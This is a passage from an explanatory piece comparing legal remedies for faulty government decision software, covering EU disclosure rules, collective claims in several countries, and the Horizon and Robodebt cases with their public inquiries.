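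American discovery would help claimants who suspect a fault but cannot describe it. EU countries have accepted a limited form of discovery against manufacturers. A 2024 directive on defective products, which covers software, requires that courts be able to order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The directive does not cover an authority's own decisions, and full American discovery would be too expensive for most benefit disputes. A right to have an expert run the authority's program on the claimant's facts would cost far less.

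Group claims already exist in parts of the Continent, with limits:

- France has allowed them in its administrative courts since 2016, first for matters such as discrimination and personal data, and widened them in 2025.
- Italy has allowed a collective action against inefficient public bodies since 2009, but it does not provide compensation.
- Germany created a collective action for damages in 2023, but only for consumers and small businesses suing companies.

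A collective claim for repayment would suit software errors, because the same mistake usually affects everyone in the same position. Such claims can be expensive, as the British and Australian settlements show. Lawyers and investors took most of the first Horizon settlement, so a legislature that introduces collective claims should decide in advance who pays the legal and funding costs.

Public inquiries are harder to copy. The Robodebt Royal Commission, led by a former chief justice of Queensland, could compel ministers and officials to give evidence and hand over documents. On the Continent, parliamentary committees usually do this work. A Dutch committee examined the childcare benefits scandal in 2020, and the government resigned over its report in January 2021. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force an inquiry, which protects the opposition. A French committee has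 at most six months. Politicians on these committees have an interest in the outcome, and a retired judge with a year and a staff of lawyers can go through far more documents than they can.

The Robodebt commission also recommended that, in future systems, agencies tell people in plain language that they use automated decisions, offer a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available for experts to check. France had put most of this into law in 2016. The Australian list has no consequence for agencies that do not comply, and the French experience suggests it needs one.
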